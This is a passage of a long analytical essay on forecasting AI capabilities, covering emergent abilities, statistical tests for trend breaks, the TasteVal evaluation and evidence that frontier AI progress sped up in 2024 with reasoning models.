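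To see whether the same happens in language models, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They ran this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into one group scoring near 0% and another at or above 25%, the guessing level. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

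Much of this gap comes from learning to give a valid answer, since a model that picks one of four letters at random gets 25%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about answer format than about knowledge. It also saves compute by resetting the last layers instead of training from scratch, and training from scratch may produce more or less variation.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model, using Pythia, a public set of language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns the task needs, meaning which earlier words to draw on. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that scoring by accuracy can produce false jumps, but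 reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous measurements of the model's internals. A change inside the model that coincides with the jump is much harder to attribute to the scoring rule. But all of these models are tiny by current standards.

### Why single tasks remain hard to predict

Average scores across many tasks are fairly predictable as compute grows, but scores on single tasks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how benchmark scores depend on pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

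Besides jumps, the other 61% include cases where scores fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. Zhao and colleagues' clusters explain some of these cases. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over certain ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace an added difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over other text it could produce. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right option but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options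 too.

This brings the two sides closer together. Du and colleagues had made the same point against using only the probability of the correct text, which can rise while the model still cannot tell right options from wrong ones. A smooth metric is useful for forecasting only if it tracks the ability being forecast.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this literature that carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have matching capabilities, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. This supports using loss as the horizontal axis, but loss is of limited help in comparing successive releases because developers change their training data between generations.

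### When only the finished task counts

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score but gradual under a finer one. The answer depends on what the score is for. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the mirage argument is that a continuous metric can make a jump predictable, which doesn't rule out using pass-or-fail metrics.

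A user who needs all 50 steps done correctly and can't check the result gets almost nothing from a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and a lot from one that does so 99% of the time. For this user the sudden rise is real. If the user can recognise a failed attempt and start again, the average number of attempts per finished task falls from 194 at 90% per-step accuracy to 13 at 95%, 2.7 at 98% and 1.7 at 99%. The largest drop comes while the success rate for the whole task is still below 10%.

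The per-step score is also only a rough guide to success on the whole task. If a model with 95% accuracy per step learns to catch and fix half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 97.5% and its task success rises from 7.7% to 28%. A forecast based on first-try accuracy per step would miss this gain.

The question matters for safety because developers plan around how abruptly abilities can appear. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's approach on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test safety measures on current models and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress may be in calendar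 time.

Jumps on single tasks don't contradict this assumption, because unrelated jumps largely cancel out in a measure of general capability. But a single ability can be dangerous by itself. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. Evaluators who count only completed attacks will probably see no successes in a short test, while those who score each step will see that the model already completes most of them. Scoring each step gives a warning here, as long as the missing ability improves gradually.

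The dispute hasn't ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as appearing suddenly, then notes that the suddenness is contested. Zhilin Zhao's book on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), covers apparent jumps caused by metrics in the same chapter as mathematical models of emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a scoring rule can turn gradual improvement into a jump, and that it probably did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. Their critics showed that some thresholds and clusters remain under continuous measures, so a sudden rise under exact match could be either an artifact or a real break. The evidence for real breaks comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks, and nobody has trained a frontier model enough times to learn how much of a jump between two releases is due to chance.

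## How can a break be tested for statistically?

A sudden rise between two releases could be an artifact, a lucky training run or a real break. Economists developed tests to distinguish breaks from chance, mostly for series such as national output, which have far more data points than a typical benchmark. The analyst fits the data with and without a break, then calculates how often chance alone would make the fit with a break that much better.

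### A break at a known date

The simplest version is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. It requires a date chosen in advance, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The analyst fits one straight line to all n points and adds up the squared errors, S₁. Then the analyst fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up their squared errors, S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

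F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4)).

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, and the 4 is the total (a level and a slope for each line). If a single line is correct and the errors are independent draws from one bell curve, F exceeds 4.5 only 5% of the time with twelve points. With six points, that threshold rises to 19.

The Chow test finds a highly significant break in the first six scores of the earlier example of steady growth (1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50 and 73.1%), although they contain none. A line through the last three scores is 4.6 times as steep as a line through the first three. The squared errors sum to 330 with a single line and 3.1 with two, so F is 106. If one straight line were correct, chance would produce an F that large less than 1% of the time.

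The calculation correctly shows that one straight line fits these scores badly, but it compares one line only with two lines, so a smooth curve can be mistaken for a break. Collecting more scores along the same S-shaped curve makes the false break more statistically significant, because extra data average out random noise but not curvature. Converting these scores to log-odds would remove the false break, but we rarely know the correct scale this exactly for real benchmarks.

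### Searching for the date

Analysts usually notice a bend first and look for its date afterwards. The maximum-F test, or sup-F test, runs a Chow test at every plausible date and keeps the largest F. That F needs a higher threshold than a single Chow test would, because the largest of many results is more likely to be high by chance. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so their combined false-positive rate is lower than if they were independent.

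The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993 and published corrected values in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003). When straight lines are fitted to a long series, the 5% threshold for F is 2.99 for a test at a single date, 5.86 for a search over the middle 70% of the data and 6.40 for a search over the middle 90%. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends searching the middle 70%, because estimates based on a few points at either end are misleading.

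These thresholds are too low for short series. With a fixed break date, F exceeds 2.99 by chance 25% of the time with six points and 11% of the time with twelve, instead of 5%. Andrews's theory also assumes that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the sample, whereas the calendar date in a trend line always increases.

An analyst can use a bootstrap instead of the table. They fit the single line, create thousands of artificial series by adding random errors to it, and repeat the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as that of the real series. Using a bootstrap can change the conclusion even with a lot of data. Hansen tested a forecasting model of US output on about fifty years of quarterly data and got a p-value of 0.008 from the large-sample theory, but 0.106 from a bootstrap that kept the explanatory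 variables fixed.

The date of a break is also uncertain. The best-fitting break in Hansen's example was at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, which doesn't include the estimate. Hansen is unsure whether the second method's intervals are too wide.

The search has little power to detect breaks near the end of a series, the ones forecasters most need to know about. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found that conclusions about a slowdown after 1990 varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. The same could happen with an index such as the ECI, where later scores shift the estimates for earlier models.

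### Several breaks, or a choice between models

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks. As Hansen explains, an analyst can test for two breaks jointly by trying every pair of dates. Trying every combination becomes impractical with more breaks, but Bai and Perron found an algorithm whose computation grows only with the square of the number of points, however many breaks there are. Alternatively, an analyst can find one break, split the series there and test each part again. In a long series with two breaks, the first search will find one of them.

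Each additional break requires more data. If every line needs at least three points, two breaks require nine, which is as many as some benchmark series have. The method also has the same weakness as the Chow test. A score that rises steadily on the logit scale from 1.8% to 98.2% over eight years splits neatly into three lines with slopes of 5, 23 and 5 percentage points a year, so an analyst could report both an acceleration and a slowdown even though the growth rate on the logit scale never changed.

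Segmented regression usually makes the lines meet, so that it fits a kink without a jump. Analysts often choose the number of segments with an information criterion. For a fit with q parameters and squared errors S, the Akaike criterion (AIC) is

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2q,

and the lowest value wins. A kink adds two parameters, the change of slope and its date. With twelve points, the AIC therefore prefers the kink if it reduces the squared errors by more than 28%. The Bayesian criterion (BIC), which replaces the 2 with ln n, requires 34%, and the small-sample version of the AIC requires 60%. Noise alone produces a 28% reduction about 9% of the time at a fixed date, and more often if the analyst picks the best date. The ordinary AIC is thus a lenient test for a series this short.

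An information criterion also can't choose a curve that the analyst left out. Li (2004), in *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks*, used a related criterion to date breaks in China's output and showed that it is valid only among models whose residuals (the errors a fit leaves) are well behaved. When we fit a straight line to the six scores above, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in between. This pattern means the line has the wrong shape, so the analyst should try curves before adding a break.

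### Records, release dates and start dates

Benchmark series also violate the assumption that errors are independent. If one model gets a lucky score, later models must beat it to enter a frontier series, so the luck affects which points come next. The best score can also rise just because developers release more models. If they go from two models a quarter to ten, with the same average ability and spread, the best score in a quarter will be about one standard deviation higher on average.

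Luck can also carry over when each model builds on the last, so that the series is a random walk around its trend and can drift into what looks like a new slope. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists three major innovations in the field, including tests that distinguish such series from broken trends. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise varies in size. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which lets the artificial errors be larger where the real ones were. For a frontier series, it would be better still to simulate all the releases, pick out the records and then search for a break, because this reproduces the selection as well as the noise.

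Developers also choose when to release their models. Suppose ability rises by 1 unit a month and a company finishes models in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, but holds the third one back for three months. When plotted by release date, ability appears to grow by 0.57 units a month between the second and third models and by 4 units a month between the third and fourth, although growth was constant when measured by completion date.

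Finally, the analyst chooses a start date for the data. Ho and colleagues mainly used data from 2023 onwards because earlier data were sparse, and they acknowledged that this choice risked overfitting. Including the older data lowered their estimate of average frontier progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. An analyst who tries five start dates and eight break dates has run forty tests, and Andrews's thresholds correct for the search over break dates but not for the search over start dates.

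### A break detector on artificial data

We can test a break detector on data where we know the answer. Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose capability rises in a straight line and then suddenly speeds up, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Their example settings use 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between about 5% and 95% count. The detector gets the scores but not the capabilities behind them.

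The detector estimates each model's capability from its scores. It then fits two lines to the frontier models, selecting the break date as part of the fit. It reports an acceleration if the second slope is steep enough compared with the first, without using a significance test.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the detector detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, or 10 to 15 new models at a rate of 60 a year. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

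That speed comes with the false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, 38% on average and between 14% and 54% across settings, so some of the quick detections may also have been luck. False alarms could be more common in practice, because the simulated trends were straight lines and the detector was not tested on smooth curves.

Suppose that before seeing the data, we thought there was a 20% chance that progress had sped up. Even if the detector never misses a real acceleration, this is how much its report should change our minds:

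| False-alarm rate | Factor by which a detection multiplies the odds | Chance of a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 83% |
| 14% | 7.1 | 64% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 40% |
| 54% | 1.9 | 32% |

At the average false-alarm rate, an acceleration is still less likely than not. The 2024 break that the same detector found in real scores therefore needs support from other evidence. Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly ad hoc" and recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. They also suggest sequential testing methods, which correct for the added chances of a false alarm when someone reruns a detector after every release.

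### TasteVal: one measure with a break and one without

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found a break in the trend on one measure of research ability and a single trend on another. It measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposes experiments on eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent runs them with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The evaluation compares the model's result on each problem with the best attempt by a human expert.

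The compute multiplier measures efficiency. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier measures only the final result, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in each measure's exponential trend, trying every release date with at least three models on each side. They compared the largest F-statistic with those from 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals from a single-trend fit.

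| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Date of largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The choice of threshold changes the result in the second column. An F of 7.2 is above Andrews's large-sample threshold of 5.86, so by that threshold we would have found a break in both measures. If someone had chosen the break date in advance, an F of 7.2 from the 17 models in the fit would have a p-value of about 0.008. The bootstrap accounts for both the search and the small sample, and gives a p-value of 0.12. A test on 17 models could easily miss a modest change, so this result isn't evidence that the performance trend stayed constant.

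Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break date again each time. This gave a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time of the faster trend in the compute multiplier. The break date again fell on 11 December, the release of GPT-5.2, in 48% of the samples, and usually on a nearby release in the rest. Keeping the date fixed would have given a narrower interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months, which ignores the uncertainty about when the change happened.

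The result also held up in their sensitivity checks. They measured every model directly against the experts instead of linking it through intermediate models, changed which models formed those links, and required the two lines to meet. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation. A break appeared in 82% of the samples when they dropped the two newest models, and in at least 91% in every other variation, so the apparent speed-up doesn't depend on one or two recent releases. The compute multiplier also bends at GPT-5.2 when plotted against the ECI (p = 0.003), so faster growth in the ECI alone can't explain the bend.

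However, the variations don't include a smooth curve. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the residuals from the single trend are negative in the middle and positive at both ends, the same pattern as in the six-score example. Their test is strong evidence against a constant doubling time over the whole period, but it doesn't distinguish a sudden change in December 2025 from a doubling time that shortened gradually.

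The two measures also diverge, which is another reason to consider a curve. From OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier 4-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold. This may be because scores improve slowly late in a run. If experts need many hours for their last small gains, a slightly better model can match their final score in far less time. The compute multiplier would then climb faster as models approached expert level, even if their final results kept improving at the same rate.

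### Testing the break against smooth curves

The remedy is to compare the broken line with several smooth curves, as Epoch AI did with eight curves for the 2024 speed-up. For a bounded score, these could include a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling and a Gompertz curve. For a quantity that grows exponentially, they should include a curve whose growth rate changes gradually. The analyst can then generate the bootstrap series from the best smooth curve instead of a straight line. If the search finds equally large breaks in many of those series, the smooth curve can explain the bend.

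It's also better to score the candidates on data not used in the fit, because a flexible curve can follow noise. Scores on fitted and held-out data can disagree. When Ho and colleagues compared their logistic curve with the cut-off line, the AIC favoured the logistic by 18 points, which analysts would normally treat as decisive. But cross-validation, in which each curve is repeatedly fitted to nine-tenths of the data and tested on the rest, slightly favoured the line, with a mean squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0098 for the logistic.

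For trends over time, the hidden data should be the latest scores. A randomly hidden score usually has neighbours on both sides, and there a kink and a smooth bend give almost the same prediction. They differ much more when extended into the future. These are the predictions for the next three years from fits to the six scores above:

| Year | Actual score | One line | Two lines | Logistic curve |
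|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88.1% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 88.1% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 93.3% | 119.3% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 107.8% | 142.4% | 98.2% |

The two lines fitted the first six scores far better than the single line did, but they predict the next three much worse. The logistic curve is exact only because it was used to generate these scores, and real data would give a less clear result. An analyst with a longer series can repeat the test from several cut-off dates, fitting only the scores available at each date and predicting those of the next few releases.

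When a data series is short, the best test is often to publish the competing forecasts and wait for new results. Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal. Six months after that model's release, the frontier multiplier should be about 9.2 if it keeps doubling every three months, about 3.1 if it returns to the earlier 14-month doubling time, and above 9.2 if the doubling time is still shortening.

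## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Several analyses conclude that frontier AI models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. The main estimates all use benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected:

| Analysis | Slower pace (a year) | Faster pace (a year) | Ratio | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 capability units | 0.689 capability units | 1.95 | April 2024 |
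| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 ECI points | 15.5 ECI points | 1.85 | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to 1 September 2026 | 6 ECI points (non-reasoning models) | 14 ECI points (reasoning models) | 2.2 | September 2024 |

Ho and colleagues got their figures by running their break detector on real scores. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the detector's threshold of 2, so by their own rule they didn't detect an acceleration. Because the detector's false-alarm rate averages 38%, a ratio slightly above 2 would also have been weak evidence.

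Epoch AI's estimate of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year is nearly the same as Ho and colleagues' result when both are in the same units. GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. This conversion puts Ho and colleagues' two slopes at 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement adds little confidence.

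For that estimate, Epoch AI used the 17 record-setting models among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two lines that meet at a kink and tried 5,000 dates for it. The Akaike criterion was 43.6 for the kinked line and 48.8 for a single straight line, which Epoch AI converts into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the kink. The small-sample version of the criterion would cut those odds to about 2.2 to 1.

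The kinked line also beat the straight line in 90% of resampled datasets. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two models, but resampling doesn't measure how often a steady trend would produce an equally good kink by chance. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

METR's time horizons come from a separate set of tasks, and they also grow faster from 2024 on. Epoch AI estimates a 40% speed-up, with a break in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, estimates that the growth rate about doubled on a logarithmic scale, from roughly 3.3-fold a year to tenfold. The essay averages METR's trend for 2024 and 2025 with a faster one for 2025 alone, which partly explains its higher estimate.

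### Why the rates differ

The slower pace is 8 points a year in one Epoch AI analysis and 6 in the other, mainly because the analyses start at different times. The 8-point estimate includes the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the record rose by about 7 points. The 6-point estimate starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, almost a year before the next record.

The two analyses also divide the models differently. One splits them at April 2024, so every later record counts towards the fast line. The other splits them by type, so the slow line continues until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, overlapping in time with the first reasoning models.

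The estimates of the faster pace also differ (15.5 against 14), partly because the two segments of the kinked line must meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain, the kinked line can only represent it as a steeper slope.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A contest between one straight line and one kinked line can't rule out a smooth curve. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted eight candidates, where y is the measure and t is time in years:

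| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if the Bayesian criterion prefers them | At most one break, at a fitted date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
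| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that rises with a fitted power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

It used four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two by estimating latent capability from individual results. One is a mathematics index that combines MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set), FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena. The other uses only WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

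Each measure went through the test in four forms:

- the models that set a record when released
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records

The last form guards against a false speed-up when developers simply release models more often. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

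Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on what followed. It then repeated the process, adding one more observation each time. Epoch AI decided in advance to use errors over the next six months as the main measure, to balance the need for a real forecast against the short history available.

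Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. Reasoning models started higher, and their trend was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models predicted best.

Unlike the piecewise line, the split doesn't require a search for a break date, so it avoids the false alarms that such a search produces. But it also has an unfair advantage, because the forecaster must know which type each future model will be, and the other seven curves don't use that information. Epoch AI also knew by 2026 that reasoning models had done well, so the split wasn't a prediction made in 2024.

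Epoch AI couldn't determine which faster-than-linear curve is right. On any single measure, several of them predicted about as well as the split. It found these near-ties by dropping one observation at a time (or a tenth of a daily series) and keeping every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. It calls this method approximate rather than a formal test.

Later scores suggest that the pace has been constant since the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the record among reasoning models rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If growth were exponential or hyperbolic, the second rate would be clearly higher than the first. But the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone means the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so a slight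 change in pace is still possible.

### Models without reasoning as a comparison group

A kink in a single series shows only that something changed around that date. Developers might have spent more on compute, or the tests might have changed. Comparing models with and without the new training method helps check for such causes, because they should speed up measured progress in both groups. Economists reason the same way when they compare a region that changed a law with a neighbour that didn't.

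In December 2024, the best reasoning models scored well above the best non-reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on December 11, set the record for non-reasoning models with an ECI of 135.2. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released six days later, scored 142.7. A change that raised all models' scores equally can't explain this gap.

But this argument holds only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they aren't. Developers may have given their best base models, most of their compute and their strongest researchers to reasoning. After o1, they also had less reason to pursue record scores with non-reasoning models, which would flatten that group's trend line. The groups overlap for less than six months, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering, which a chart by date doesn't show.

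Epoch AI also says that the division isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more inference compute, relying more on reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning. The division shows only the combined effect of these changes.

A better comparison uses closely related models from one developer, with and without reasoning. Epoch AI's data contain several such pairs:

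| Developer | Without reasoning | ECI | With reasoning | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

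The DeepSeek pair is especially useful because the company built both models on the same base and released them 25 days apart, so size, date and developer can't explain the gap between them. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute than V3. By Ho and colleagues' relation between compute and capability, that much extra compute would normally add about 0.7 points, a tenth of the actual gap.

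Google's gap is much smaller, though the 90% interval for Flash Thinking is 8 points wide. Moonshot's gap includes four months of other improvements. Even so, the pairs are good evidence that reasoning caused a jump of typically around 6 points, about five months of progress at the current pace.

They are weaker evidence of a lasting difference in slope. If reasoning models gained 14 points a year and ordinary ones 6, the gap within such pairs should widen by about 8 points a year, or 4 points between January and July 2025. The three larger gaps show no widening, but four noisy pairs are too few to rule it out.

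The jump would also appear on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The slopes are harder to compare, because the non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning records from 137 to 162. The slopes' ratio of 2.2 measures the relative speed of progress only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress in both ranges.

### Did ordinary models speed up first?

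The fitted date suggests that reasoning models don't explain the whole speed-up. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the April break. Ho and colleagues note that their breakpoint comes several months before the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI's release.

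The break appears early partly because Epoch AI's two lines have to meet. When a method doesn't allow jumps, the steeper line must start early to reach the higher level in time, so a jump in September can look like a change in slope in the spring. The separate trend lines in Epoch AI's later analysis show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024.

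However, progress among non-reasoning models also sped up. Their record barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Only about 3.5 of those points came before the first reasoning model in September, but they came in less than four months, so the record was already rising at about 11 points a year. The published slope of 6 points a year is an average over both periods.

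A single model has a large effect on this slope. Fitting a line to the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards gives 10.8 points a year:

| Treatment of GPT-4 (March 2023) | Non-reasoning slope | Ratio of reasoning to non-reasoning slope |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimated ECI of 126.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| The lower ECI of its June 2023 version, 121.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Left out | 10.8 | 1.3 |

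GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so none of these treatments is obviously wrong. The choice hardly affects the jump, since leaving GPT-4 out widens the gap between the lines on 12 September 2024 from 4.7 points to 4.9.

Later models without a long chain of thought also fit the steeper line better. Extended to July 2025, it predicts 141.3 for the best such model, while the line that includes GPT-4 predicts 137.9, and Kimi K2 scored 140.6. For September 2025 the predictions are 143.5 and 139.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8. (Its score is very uncertain, and training on text from reasoning models could have lifted both.)

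The 2024 speed-up may combine faster improvement in non-reasoning models, which began early in the year, with a jump from reasoning models in the autumn. The cause of the earlier change is unclear. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of other models that the record stood still until they caught up, in which case the flat year and the fast year after it are part of one steady trend. Better post-training, including reinforcement learning, could also have improved chat models before any developer released a reasoning model.

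### Was it a speed-up or a replacement?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) accepts that reasoning mattered but disputes its effect on the trend. In its model, overall capability is the product of two components, the base model and reasoning. Base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off because further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning kept overall capability growing, but gains from reasoning may soon level off too. A single curve drawn through overall capability would hide both changes.

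OpenAI's perplexity figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account of pretraining. But non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the year to February 2025, which doesn't fit a general plateau outside reasoning unless better post-training produced most of the gain. Reasoning models hadn't levelled off by mid-2026 either. Their record score rose from 156.2 in February to 162.5 in June.

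*METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the fast pace will be temporary, but for a different reason. While reinforcement learning is a small share of developers' compute spending, they can multiply that share many times over with little effect on the total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The essay predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would still leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

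### Could the measures share a fault?

Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizons may not be independent confirmation of a speedup, because both measures join easier tests to harder ones by fitting logistic curves. If the harder tests depend more on the skills that reasoning models have, both series will bend upward as frontier models reach those tests. The ECI fits a separate slope for each benchmark, but newer benchmarks whose curves have a different shape could still produce a kink where they join the older ones.

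A change of tests is a poor explanation for the gap between V3 and R1, because the models came out less than a month apart. It is a better explanation for the faster progress of ordinary models in early 2024, where no such comparison exists. Refitting the index using only benchmarks from before 2024 would be one way to check. If the speed-up still appeared, the newer tests couldn't have caused it, though many of the older tests are now too saturated to measure recent models well.

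The speed-up may also be real but narrow. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that progress in mathematics drives much of the ECI's rise at the high end. Progress may not have sped up as much in skills such as writing or judgement, where answers are harder to check.

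WeirdML V2 didn't show a speed-up even though it is also a programming test with automatic scoring, so easy checking can't be enough to produce one. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual restrictions matter, because developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

The WeirdML trend may also look steady because a break went undetected. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a small change would be easy to miss. WeirdML's slope is also shallow, so a jump of 5 ECI points would raise a score of 50% to only 60%.

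### What each reading predicts

The competing accounts of 2024 make different predictions, which new or refitted data could test:

| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning brought a jump but no lasting change of slope | Gaps between matched models with and without reasoning stay near 6 points |
| Reasoning also made progress permanently faster | Those gaps widen by several points a year, and the fast pace outlasts the rapid growth in reinforcement learning |
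| The fast pace is temporary | Gains fall back towards 6 to 8 ECI points a year once reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute |
| Progress follows a smooth accelerating curve | Yearly gains keep growing, with no new method to account for it |
| The tests produced the bend | The speed-up disappears when the index uses only benchmarks from before 2024 |
| The speed-up is confined to checkable skills | Long-running tests of other skills show no break in 2024 |

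The matched pairs are the easiest of these to extend, since a developer can train two versions of one base model and give them the same tests. The comparison works only if the version without reasoning wasn't trained on the other version's answers. If it was, the gap between them will shrink even while reasoning keeps speeding up progress for both.

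## Is the time-horizon curve exponential, or the first half of an S?

Whatever caused the 2024 speed-up, forecasters also need to know how long the fast pace will last. Much of the debate is about METR's time horizons. Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so reaching a maximum score couldn't explain a flattening in the curve.

### How METR turns pass rates into hours

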